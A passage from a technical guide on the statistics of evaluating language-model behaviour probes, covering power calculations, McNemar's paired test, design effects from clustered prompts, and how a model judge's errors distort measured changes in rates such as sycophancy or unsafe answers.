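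Studies with human raters were smaller still. Of 117 comparisons from a 2019 conference, 69% used 100 items or fewer. In simulations with typical variation between raters, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power only for differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) audits public rankings by calculating how many items a ranking would need to detect each displayed gap with 80% power. The resolution ratio *q* is the actual number of items divided by the required number, and a gap is "resolved" if *q* is at least 1. For the running example, *q* would be 300/1,035, or 0.29.

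The first dataset covered five open models on four tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which gives 40 pairs. The 11 unresolved pairs were all 7 with gaps of 2 points or less and 4 of the 10 with gaps between 2 and 5 points. Every larger gap was resolved. The second dataset was MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions. Among the ten highest-ranked models, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours were unresolved, and this rose to 6 after adjusting for similarities between questions on the same subject.

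Kotawala also checked the required sample sizes on real answers. For three pairs with gaps of about 6 to 10 points, 1,000 random samples of the required size gave significant results 80% to 83% of the time.

A difference can be statistically significant and still count as "unresolved". Significance requires a difference of only 1.96 standard errors, while a ratio of 1 corresponds to 2.8 standard errors and a p-value of about 0.005. On HellaSwag, a test with 10,042 items, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differed by 0.46 points. That gap had a p-value of 0.049 by the usual test but a ratio of only about one half. For the other six pairs with gaps of 2 points or less, the difference was not significant under any of Kotawala's four significance tests, so the verdict for those pairs doesn't depend on the stricter standard.

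According to the paper, careless use of a power calculator can halve the calculated sample size, because some formulas include the variance of only one arm. A tester can check for this by entering 10% and 14%. For two independent arms, the result should be between 1,030 and 1,040 per arm. A result near 500 is the sample size for comparing one arm with a fixed value.

*The sample complexity of LLM evaluation* (The Machine Learning Society, 2026) calculated minimum detectable effects for three tests of ability, MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. Anand (2026) reports in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that the analysis found many published gaps were within the test's noise. This is plausible for HumanEval, where the smallest detectable rise from 80% is about 11 points with 164 questions and independent arms.

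Anand extended the question to tests scored by a language model, collecting 53 published gains in win rate, the share of answers that the judge prefers to a competing model's. The median gain was 7.0 points, and 37 of the 53 were below a noise floor of about 10 points. Anand measured this floor with one set of questions, judges and competing answers, so it may not apply to every published result. Most of the noise comes from the judge, so adding questions would barely lower the floor.

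Anand sets the floor at 1.96 standard errors without allowing for power, so a true gain exactly at the floor would be significant only half the time. Requiring 80% power would raise the floor to about 14 points, and even more of the gains would fall below it.

### Why power calculated afterwards adds nothing

After a non-significant result, testers sometimes calculate "observed power" by putting the observed rates into the power formula as if they were the true rates. In the running example this gives 33%, and a tester might then write that the retraining probably did raise the rate but the probe was too small to show it.

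The calculation can't support that claim, because it only restates the p-value. If the observed difference is *z* standard errors, observed power is almost exactly the share of a normal curve that lies below *z* − 1.96. The p-value also depends only on *z*, so each p-value has one matching observed power:

| P-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% |
| 0.13 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 73% |
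| 0.005 | 80% |

Every non-significant result therefore has an observed power below about 50%, so researchers can always blame the result on a small probe, even when the true difference is zero.

Among non-significant results, higher observed power means a smaller p-value, and so stronger evidence against the null hypothesis. It is therefore a mistake to treat a non-significant result with fairly high observed power as good evidence that nothing changed, as some people do.

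If the testers decided before the probe that a rise from 10% to 14% would matter, 33% is a legitimate figure for their power to detect that rise, whatever result they later got. The figure is uninformative if they chose 14% because it was the rate they observed.

Card and colleagues also warn against post-hoc power. Kotawala acknowledges that, for a single pair, the resolution ratio adds no information beyond the p-value, but defends it as a guide to how large a test should be. That defence is only partly convincing, because the required number of items depends on the square of the gap, which may be poorly estimated. Kotawala recalculated the required number on resampled data for the seven pairs with gaps of 2 points or less. For three of them, the results ranged from fewer items than the test contained to more.

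The running example has the same problem. Its 95% interval for the change is −1.2 to +9.2 points. Detecting a true rise of 9.2 points would take about 230 judgments per arm, while detecting a rise of 1 point would take nearly 15,000. The observed 4 points is therefore a very uncertain basis for planning the next probe, and it probably overstates the true shift if the first result was selected because it was significant. It is better to plan around the smallest change that would affect a decision, such as whether to release the model. If that change is 4 points from a base rate of 10%, the next probe needs about 1,035 judgments per arm, whatever the first probe found.

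## Shared prompts, repeated samples and clusters

The sample sizes in the previous section apply only when all judgments are independent, and in most probes they are not. Testers usually give both versions of a model the same prompts, which can make a change much easier to detect. They also often sample several answers per prompt or write many variants of a few scenarios, and 300 judgments collected this way can provide far less information than 300 independent ones.

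### McNemar's test

If both arms answer the same 300 prompts, each prompt has a pair of verdicts. The running example could look like this:

| | Flagged after | Not flagged after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged before | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Not flagged before | 20 | 250 | 270 |
| Total | 42 | 258 | 300 |

A discordant pair is a prompt whose two answers get different verdicts. Of the 300 prompts, 20 change from "no" to "yes" and 8 change from "yes" to "no". The 22 prompts flagged in both arms and the 250 flagged in neither don't affect the difference between the arms, so the rise is (20 − 8)/300, or 4 percentage points.

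Quinn McNemar published a test based on this in 1947. If the retraining left the overall rate unchanged, a prompt that changes verdict is equally likely to change in either direction, so the 28 discordant pairs behave like 28 tosses of a fair coin. Let *b* be the number of changes to "yes" and *c* the number of changes to "no". With *b* + *c* tosses, *b* has a mean of (*b* + *c*)/2 and a standard deviation of √(*b* + *c*)/2. Its distance from the mean in standard deviations is

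z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

For the running example this is 12/√28 = 2.27, which gives a p-value of 0.023. The exact form of the test skips the normal curve and adds up the coin-toss probabilities of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8:

p = 2 × [C(28, 0) + C(28, 1) + … + C(28, 8)] / 2²⁸ = 0.036

The mid-p version gives 0.024. All three are below 0.05, whereas Pearson's test, which ignores the pairing, gave 0.13 for the same rates.

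The interval for the difference also becomes narrower. Its standard error is

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

which is 1.75 points here, compared with 2.65 for independent arms. The 95% interval is +0.6 to +7.4 points.

The same two rates can come from very different numbers of discordant pairs:

| "No" to "yes" | "Yes" to "no" | Discordant share | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 4% | 0.0005 |
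| 20 | 8 | 9% | 0.036 |
| 22 | 10 | 11% | 0.0501 |
| 30 | 18 | 16% | 0.11 |
| 38 | 26 | 21% | 0.17 |

The last row shows roughly what a tester would see if the verdict before retraining did not help predict the verdict after it. McNemar's exact p-value is then 0.17, the same as Fisher's for independent arms.

Testers should therefore publish all four cells of the table. Petrov and colleagues ran both versions of Qwen3-4B on the same 504 problems and found 23 fewer sycophantic answers after fine-tuning. By McNemar's *z*, that fall is significant if at most 137 problems (27%) changed verdict. Two unrelated sets of answers with these rates would differ on about half the problems. The two rates alone don't show how many verdicts changed, so readers can't tell from them whether the fall is significant.

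### Power with paired answers

The power calculation needs one more input than before, the discordant share ψ, which is the expected fraction of prompts that change verdict. Score each prompt +1 for a change to "yes", −1 for a change to "no" and 0 otherwise. The average score is the difference δ. The average squared score is ψ, because both kinds of change square to 1. The variance of a score is therefore ψ if there is no overall change and ψ − δ² if there is one, and the number of pairs needed for 80% power is

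n = [ 1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − δ²) ]² / δ²

For 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, a paired design needs roughly 7.85 × ψ/δ² pairs, where ψ is the share of pairs whose two judgments differ and δ is the shift to be detected. With the running example's ψ of 9.3%, detecting a 4-point shift takes about 455 pairs, whereas independent arms would need 1,035 judgments each. With 300 pairs, power is about 62%, compared with 33% for independent arms of 300 judgments each, though the exact test has a little less power than 62%.

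| Discordant share | Pairs needed for a 4-point shift | Smallest shift detectable with 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 240 | 3.6 points |
| 10% | 490 | 5.1 points |
| 20% | 980 | 7.2 points |
| 30% | 1,470 | 8.8 points |
| 50% | 2,450 | 11.4 points |

Pairing helps little when the discordant share is close to p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁), its value for unrelated answers. For rates of 10% and 14%, that value is 21%, and the formula gives about 1,040 pairs, almost the same as without pairing. This happens if all prompts are equally likely to provoke the behaviour, since the prompt then does not help predict the verdict. It also happens if the two models are so different that they fail on unrelated prompts.

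A tester can estimate the discordant share in advance by running the old model twice on the same prompts. If the answers are random, some verdicts will differ between the two runs. Retraining will usually add to that number, so it is best to plan for a somewhat larger share. Because verdicts can differ by chance, a single discordant pair doesn't show that retraining changed the model's behaviour on that prompt.

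### A paired study with puzzling intervals

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used McNemar's test to look for hidden biases in seven language models' decisions on job, loan and university applications. For each suspected bias, their software wrote two versions of every application that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the text, and counted the discordant pairs of decisions. They reported an effect only if it was significant and the model rarely cited the attribute in its reasoning.

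They found 52 such effects, each based on 766 to 2,500 pairs. The effects averaged 3.4 percentage points and ranged from 1.5 to 6.0. If 10% of pairs are discordant, a probe with 300 pairs would detect a 3.4-point shift less than half the time.

Only 35 of the 52 published 95% intervals exclude zero, which seems to contradict the tests. Arcuschin and colleagues required p-values below a threshold between 0.0003 and 0.0016 to allow for the many attributes tested. An effect that passes even the loosest threshold is at least 3.16 standard errors from zero, so a 95% interval with the same standard error must exclude zero.

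The intervals are the problem. The paper computes them by the Agresti–Caffo method, which treats the two sets of decisions as independent and so ignores the pairing. For several effects it also prints the McNemar p-value, which is enough to work out roughly what a paired interval would be:

| Effect | Size | Published interval | McNemar p-value | Approximate paired interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
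| Claude Sonnet 4, ethnicity, loans | 6.0 | 2.7 to 9.3 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.4 to 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B, formal tone, loans | 4.4 | 1.4 to 7.3 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 to 5.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, gender, admissions | 4.3 | 1.0 to 7.6 | 0.0001 | 2.1 to 6.5 |
| QwQ-32B, Spanish, hiring | 4.0 | 0.3 to 7.7 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 to 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, religion, loans | 3.7 | 0.4 to 7.0 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.2 to 5.2 |

The paired intervals are between two fifths and two thirds as wide as the published ones. One of the published intervals that include zero is for African-American names in Gemma 3 12B's hiring decisions. The effect is 3.3 points, with an interval of −0.2 to +6.8. Since this effect passed the test, its paired interval can be no wider than about +1.3 to +5.3. The same reasoning applies to the other 16 effects whose published intervals include zero, so the paper understates its evidence by reporting that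 67% of the effects have intervals that exclude zero. The software also stopped collecting data early when an effect looked strong, which tends to exaggerate the size of those effects.

### Are 300 questions enough for a 6-point gap?

Sourada, Vendrame and Hajič (2026) wrote software for *Music I Care About* that generates multiple-choice questions about pieces of music, which a model receives as audio, sheet music or text notation. They concluded that 300 questions are enough to detect an effect of 6 percentage points.

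Under the paired formula, one run of 300 questions can detect a 6-point gap with 80% power only if the discordant share, the fraction of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right, is at most about 14%. Most of the models tested scored between 39% and 46%. If two models scored 40% and 46% and their results were independent, the discordant share would be 49%, and 300 questions would reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points. A share of 14% would need a correlation of about 0.7 between the models' results, which is high for different models on a test where many correct answers are guesses.

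The claim comes from a different calculation, in which Sourada and colleagues drew ten random sets of 300 questions, measured each model's accuracy on every set, and compared models with a paired t-test on the ten accuracies. That test uses about 3,000 answers per model. Even for two unrelated models, the standard error of the gap falls from about 4.0 points with one set to about 1.3 points with ten, which makes a 6-point gap easy to detect.

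They then ranked eight models on a single set of 300. The leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was nearly 13 points ahead of the next model, a gap that is significant even without pairing (p = 0.002). The second-place and last-place models scored 46.3% and 39.3%. That 7-point gap exceeds the supposedly sufficient 6, but its p-value without pairing is 0.08.

The 300 items are also not independent. They are 100 questions, each asked in three formats, and all are about the same ten chorales.

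### The design effect

A cluster is a group of judgments that tend to agree because they share a prompt, template or scenario. The intra-cluster correlation ρ measures how strongly they agree. It is 0 if two judgments from the same cluster are no more alike than two from different clusters, and 1 if all judgments within each cluster are the same.

Take *k* clusters of *m* judgments each, with an overall rate *p*. Each judgment has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and each pair of judgments within a cluster has covariance ρ*p*(1 − *p*). A cluster contains *m* judgments and *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of its number of flags is

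m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × ρp(1 − p) = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Adding up the *k* clusters and dividing by the square of the total number of judgments, *N* = *km*, gives the variance of the rate:

[p(1 − p)/N] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the usual binomial variance. The second is the design effect, the amount by which clustering multiplies that variance. Dividing *N* by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent judgments that would carry as much information as the *N* clustered ones.

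For 30 prompts with 10 answers each and a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same prompt, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 300 judgments give as much precision as 300/3.7, or about 81, independent ones. At a rate of 10%, the standard error is 3.3 percentage points instead of 1.7.

| 300 judgments as | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.3 | Worth at ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts × 1 answer | 300 | 300 | 300 |
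| 150 prompts × 2 answers | 273 | 231 | 188 |
| 60 prompts × 5 answers | 214 | 136 | 88 |
| 30 prompts × 10 answers | 158 | 81 | 47 |
| 10 prompts × 30 answers | 77 | 31 | 16 |

Collecting more answers per prompt eventually stops helping, because the effective sample size can't exceed *k*/ρ however large *m* becomes. With 30 prompts and a correlation of 0.3, the limit is 100 independent judgments. Elkins and Chun collected 420 answers per arm from 14 dilemmas, and at the same correlation those answers would be equivalent to about 43 independent judgments.

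A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Miller measured the effect of clustering on three tests of Anthropic's models:

| Test | What the questions in a cluster share | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | a passage of text | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | a mathematics problem, in different languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | a passage of text | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

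The square of each ratio is the design effect. MGSM has 250 problems, each in ten languages, so its design effect of 3.5 implies a correlation of 0.28 between scores on versions of the same problem. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and with a design effect of 9.3 they are equivalent to about 1,030 independent questions.

To calculate the clustered standard error, Miller starts from the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of judgments in the same cluster:

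SE = √( SE₀² + (1/N²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the overall rate, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different judgments *i* and *j* that share a cluster. A product is positive if both judgments lie on the same side of s̄. If judgments in a cluster tend to agree, the positive products outweigh the negative ones and the standard error grows.

For yes-or-no judgments, the tester can get the same standard error more easily by subtracting the expected number of flags from each cluster's actual number, squaring the results, adding them up, taking the square root and dividing by *N*. For example, suppose 30 prompts with 10 answers each produce 30 flags, so each prompt is expected to have 1. Two prompts have 6 flags, one has 5, one has 4, two have 2, five have 1 and nineteen have none. The squared deviations add up to 96, and √96/300 is 3.3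 percentage points. This method doesn't require an estimate of ρ, which is about 0.3 for these counts.

### The effective sample size in a Wilson interval

A clustered standard error on its own leads back to a Wald interval, with the weaknesses it has at low rates. The simplest remedy is to keep the observed rate and use the effective sample size in the Wilson formula. In the example, *n* becomes 81.1 and the number of flags *x* becomes 10% of that, or 8.1:

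centre = (8.1 + 1.92) / (81.1 + 3.84) = 11.8%

half-width = 1.96 × √( 81.1 × 0.09 + 0.96 ) / 84.9 = 6.6 points

The interval is 5.2% to 18.4%, almost twice as wide as the 7.1% to 13.9% for independent judgments. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people per household or district. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples*, published by Statistics Canada, gives the theory for using Wilson's method on such data. With few clusters, the estimated design effect is uncertain, so statisticians commonly replace 1.96 with the corresponding value of the t distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom as a precaution. For 30 prompts that value is 2.05, which widens the interval to 5.0% to 18.9%.

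The power calculation for two arms with separate prompts can also use the effective sample size. With 30 prompts per arm and 10 answers per prompt, the smallest detectable rise from 10% is about 17 percentage points, compared with 7.9 for 300 independent judgments per arm.

If no answer is flagged, the data give no estimate of the design effect. A tester then has to assume a correlation between answers to the same prompt or, more cautiously, count each prompt as one observation. By the rule of three, 30 prompts with no flagged answers give an upper limit of about 10% on the flag rate, and 300 independent unflagged answers give a limit of 1%.

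Bowyer and colleagues tested several intervals on simulated clustered data. They gave each cluster its own rate, scattered around the overall rate, and drew five judgments from it. The datasets had 10, 30, 100 or 300 judgments, in 2, 6, 20 or 60 clusters. The correlation within clusters varied between datasets and averaged about 0.6, so 300 judgments were typically equivalent to about 90 independent ones. Intervals that ignored the clusters were too narrow. Intervals based on Miller's clustered standard error also had poor coverage in small datasets, which is unsurprising for a variance estimated from only two or six cluster totals.

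Only a Bayesian interval based on a model of the clusters had the right coverage at all sizes. The method draws many candidate values for the overall rate and for the spread between clusters, weights each candidate by how well it explains the number of flags in every cluster, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted rates. As in the simulation for a single rate, the priors matched the distributions that generated the data, which favours this method.

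The comparison omits an obvious alternative, the Wilson interval with an effective sample size. Bowyer and colleagues included the Wilson interval only with the full number of judgments, as if there were no clusters, and wrote that they knew of no readily available frequentist method for clustered data. The adjusted interval is such a method, and the simulation provides no evidence against it. It is a reasonable choice with 60 clusters and a rate near 10%, but the Bayesian model is safer with fewer than about 20 clusters.

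### More prompts or more answers

Miller splits the variance into one part from the choice of prompts and another from the randomness of the answers. Sampling *K* answers per prompt divides the second part by *K* and leaves the first unchanged. In his example, the prompts' true rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so with one answer per prompt the first part is 1/12 and the second is 1/6. The first part's share of this total, here one third, is the intra-cluster correlation. Two answers per prompt reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

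For a comparison of two models on the same *n* prompts, his sample-size formula is

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of repeated answers from each model, *K*_A and *K*_B are the numbers of answers per prompt, and ω² is the variance between prompts of the difference between the models' true rates. If both models find the same prompts difficult, ω² is small.

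Miller applies this to a test with 198 questions and finds that raising the number of answers per question from 1 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. However, he sets ω² to 1/9 while assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the models' true rates, which gives 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12. With the correct value, the same increase in answers lowers the smallest detectable difference from 12.9 to 6.8 points. The error also affects his advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions. He calculated that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions when each score has no random part, but the correct number is 727.

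With either value, the example favours using more questions over sampling more answers to each. Ten answers to each of 198 questions make 1,980 answers per model. One answer to each of 1,980 questions would cost the same to generate and would detect differences of about 4 points. For a fixed number of answers, one answer per prompt is always the most precise design, so repeated sampling makes sense only when good prompts are scarce or expensive.

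A high correlation (ρ) between answers to the same prompt makes repeated answers less useful but pairing more useful. If retraining has changed little, pairing reduces the variance of the difference to 1 − ρ of its unpaired value. When ρ is 0.3, a paired probe needs about 30% fewer prompts per arm than one that uses different prompts in each arm.

The effects of pairing and clustering on the standard error can cancel out. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) retrained a small reasoning model to refuse more harmful requests. They tested both models with 200 prompts and 8 answers per prompt, averaged the verdicts for each prompt, and bootstrapped whole prompts, keeping both models' answers to each prompt together. The share of unsafe answers fell by 5.5 points, from 15.4% to 9.9%, with an interval of 3.5 to 7.6 points. That interval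 implies a standard error of about 1.0 points. Two separate arms of 1,600 independent answers each would give a standard error of 1.2 points, so pairing more than made up for the clustering.

McNemar's test doesn't fit data with several answers per prompt in each arm. Matching a prompt's first answer in one arm with its first answer in the other is arbitrary, and discordant pairs from the same prompt aren't independent. The tester should calculate the difference in rates between the arms for each prompt and analyse those 200 differences. If several prompts share a scenario, each scenario should contribute one difference.

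Some testers try to remove the random variation in answers by making the model always choose its most probable next word. Miller advises against this unless the model will also run that way in use. In his example, the true rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the setting turns every rate above 50% into 100% and every other rate into 0%. This triples the variance between prompts, which repeated sampling can't reduce. The setting can also change the overall rate. For example, a model with a 10% chance of a one-word sycophantic answer on every prompt would never give one.

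The setting also does not guarantee repeatable results. Latif and colleagues ran the same models twice with it, under the same recorded settings. One retrained version had an unsafe rate 3.0 points above the original model's in the first run and 5.5 points below it in the second. They based their main analysis on eight randomly sampled answers per prompt instead.

### These prompts or all prompts like them

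All the formulas so far treat the prompts as a sample from a wider population, but some testers only want to know about the prompts they have. For example, a company may run the same 300 prompts on every release because each one once caused a complaint.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), draws this distinction and calls the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the answers vary randomly. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it must also allow for the choice of questions.

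For 30 prompts with 10 answers each, a rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.3, the variance of one judgment is 0.09, of which 0.027 comes from differences between prompts and 0.063 from the randomness of the answers:

| Target | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| These 30 prompts | √(0.063/300) | 1.4 points |
| Binomial formula, clusters ignored | √(0.09/300) | 1.7 points |
| All prompts like them | √(0.027/30 + 0.063/300) | 3.3 points |

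The binomial formula gives an interval that is slightly too wide for the fixed set and much too narrow for the population. NIST shows a similar problem on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √*n* gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy (on the population of similar questions) but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy (on the questions in the test). Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

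Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a form of logistic regression that estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each language model. On data from 22 language models, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it requires more assumptions. It also separates the variance between questions from the variance within them. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which the language models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, results were consistent for each question but varied a lot between questions, while on logical fallacies the reverse was true. Repeating each question would therefore add less information about the first task than about the second.

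If the target is a fixed set of prompts and the model's answers never vary, the result has no sampling uncertainty. A rise from 30 to 42 flags is then a fact about those 300 prompts. Most conclusions from probes extend beyond the prompts tested, so they need the wider interval.

Testers aiming at the wider target must also decide what counts as a separate prompt. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build a classifier that judges the urgency of patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. Software had expanded a few seed phrases by adding various greetings, time expressions and closing lines. One phrase about a fever with a rash became 446 rows, all with the same urgency label, which Bayizere counts as one observation. The evaluation set had 17,942 rows but only nine distinct sentences. The project's release check counts sentences, so it gave no verdict.

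Counting each seed as a single observation assumes a correlation of 1 between rows from the same seed, which is too strict for a model's answers. Bayizere found that capitalisation changed the classifier's prediction for 31.5% of inputs and a single typing error for 21.0%, so rows from the same seed need not all get the same result. But a lower correlation hardly changes the conclusion. The 17,942 rows would be equivalent to about 30 independent ones at a correlation of 0.3, and to nine at a correlation of 1. At a rate of 10%, the binomial formula would give a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, while the true figure would be between 5 and 10.

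The prompts in a probe are often clustered in the same way, because a language model can turn 20 scenarios into 300 prompts in minutes. If responses to prompts from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is about 58. Generating thousands more prompts from those scenarios would never raise it above 67, but adding 20 new scenarios with 15 prompts each would double it.

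## What errors by the judge do to a measured difference

The formulas so far assume that every verdict is right, but a judge sometimes flags an answer that doesn't show the behaviour and sometimes misses one that does. If these errors are equally common in both arms, a real change looks smaller than it is. If they are more common in one arm, the probe can show a change that never happened.

### Equal errors in both arms

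A judge's sensitivity (Se) is the share of true "yes" answers that it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of true "no" answers that it leaves unflagged. If the true rate is θ, the flags come from two groups of answers:

observed rate = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classical misclassification relationship. Collecting the terms in θ gives

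observed rate = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × θ

The first term is the same in both arms, so it cancels when the tester subtracts one rate from the other:

observed difference = (Se + Sp − 1) × true difference

The factor in brackets is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random.

If 30 of 300 answers truly show the behaviour, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 27 of them on average, plus 13.5 of the other 270, so the observed rate is 13.5% instead of 10%. A third of its flags are wrong, even though 94.5% of its verdicts are right. If the true rate rises from 10% to 14%, the observed rate rises from 13.5% to 16.9%. The true change of 4 points appears as 3.4 because the judge's errors multiply the difference by 0.85 (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1).

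The judge's errors raise the number of judgments needed per arm from about 1,035 to about 1,750, by the usual sample-size formula. Most of the increase comes from the smaller measured difference, and the rest from the higher observed rates, at which judgments vary more. With 300 judgments per arm, power falls from 33% to 21%.

If the judge's error rates are the same in both arms, its errors don't increase false alarms. When the true rate is the same in both arms, the expected observed rate is too, so a test at the 5% level still rejects about 5% of the time.

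A judge's rate of agreement with human labels isn't enough to calculate how much its errors shrink a measured difference. Petrov and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 95% of validation answers. At that rate, it would make 15 errors in an arm of 300 answers. Suppose the true rate of the behaviour in that arm is 10%. If all 15 errors were missed cases, sensitivity would be 50%, a 4-point rise would appear as 2 points, and detecting it would take about 2,210 judgments per arm. If all 15 were false alarms, specificity would be 94.4%, the rise would appear as 3.8 points, and 1,540 judgments per arm would be enough. Testers should therefore publish sensitivity and specificity separately.

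Judge errors reduce power more in a paired design, because they create discordant pairs. In the paired version of the running example, 28 of 300 prompts truly change verdict. If the judge above makes its errors independently, about 52 prompts will appear to change, and detecting the shift will take about 1,170 pairs instead of 455. The loss of power is smaller if the judge tends to make the same mistake on both answers to a prompt.

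### The same judge run twice

Some errors are random. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured this randomness in five language models that judged whether an AI agent's actions were safe under a written policy. They ran each model three times on identical input, always taking the most probable next word, and counted the pairs of runs whose verdicts differed. They then reworded the policy, with three human annotators confirming that its meaning was unchanged, and measured how many more verdicts changed than in the identical reruns.

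| Judge | Pairs of identical runs that disagree | Extra changes after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points |

If 6.8% of the judge's verdicts changed between two runs on the same answers, about 20 of 300 would differ. If those changes went in random directions, the number of flags would typically move by 4 or 5, which is about 1.5 percentage points. The rate may be lower in an ordinary probe, since Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous cases.

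When the two arms are independent, the binomial formula already accounts for this randomness, because the observed rates it uses include it. A majority vote over several runs reduces the randomness but doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. A judge that gives consistent verdicts across runs may still be sensitive to rewording. Gemini 3 Flash rarely changed its verdict between runs, but its verdicts were the most affected by rewording.

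### Errors that differ between arms

Suppose retraining makes a model's answers warmer in tone but no more sycophantic, and the judge sometimes mistakes warmth for sycophancy. The judge's false-positive rate, 1 − Sp, rises from 5% to 9%. The true rate of sycophancy is 10% in both arms, but the observed rate rises from 13.5% to 17.1%. The observed rate rises by 3.6 points, less than the 4-point rise in the false-positive rate, because only the 90% of answers that are not sycophantic can become false positives.

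| Judgments per arm | Typical 95% interval for the change | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | −2.2 to +9.4 points | 23% |
| 1,000 | +0.4 to +6.8 points | 61% |
| 3,000 | +1.8 to +5.4 points | 97% |

More judgments make the interval narrower, but it stays centred on the wrong value. A larger probe therefore makes the tester more confident in a change that didn't happen.

Judge errors of this size occur in practice. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with human labellers on 300 answers in ten languages. The people labelled 136 answers unsafe (45.3%), and the judge labelled 150 unsafe (50.0%). The gap of 14 answers is slightly larger than the rise of 12 in the running example, even though the people and the judge labelled the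 same answers. A tester who compared a human-labelled baseline with a judge-labelled new arm could mistake such a gap for a change in the model.

Zhang and colleagues describe the agreement as high, but they published only the totals. Those totals fit a judge that made 14 false alarms and no other errors (sensitivity 100%, specificity 91%), but they also fit one that made 34 false alarms and missed 20 unsafe answers (sensitivity 85%, specificity 79%). If the judge and the people disagreed on at most 51 answers, the judge was significantly harsher by McNemar's *z*. The human labels may contain errors too, since people judged answers in the less widely spoken languages from machine translations.

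Arawjo gives an example in which a judge's errors in graded scores produce a false finding. Six language models scored 860 real student essays on four topics. Their averaged scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but scores from trained human raters did not (p = 0.47). The models overrated the essays on one topic and slightly underrated those on another. A check on 30 essays per topic gave a weighted kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, of 0.66, which researchers conventionally call "substantial".

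Higher agreement doesn't remove the problem. In Arawjo's simulations of yes-or-no verdicts from biased judges, the false-positive rate was about 37% even at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 5% in control simulations with unbiased judges. Arawjo concludes that researchers should never run tests on uncorrected judge scores. This is stricter than mathematically necessary, because a test for a change remains valid if the judge's errors are equal in both arms. However, testers can't know whether the errors are equal without human labels from both arms.

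Testers can also create unequal errors by changing the judge between arms. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. If the verdicts for a stored baseline came from a different judge or different instructions, testers should judge the baseline answers again.

A small human check can't rule out a bias of a few points. Detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to 9% with 80% power takes about 640 true "no" answers per arm, all labelled by people. It takes less labelling to have people reread every flagged answer without knowing which arm it came from, which in the running example means 72 answers. If the readers are reliable, this removes the false positives and leaves only the missed cases. With the judge above, the sample needed to detect a 4-point shift would fall from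 1,750 to about 1,165 judgments per arm. Rereading doesn't correct the bias that arises if the judge misses more cases in one arm than in the other.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction that solves the equation for the observed rate, *q*, to recover the true one:

θ = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

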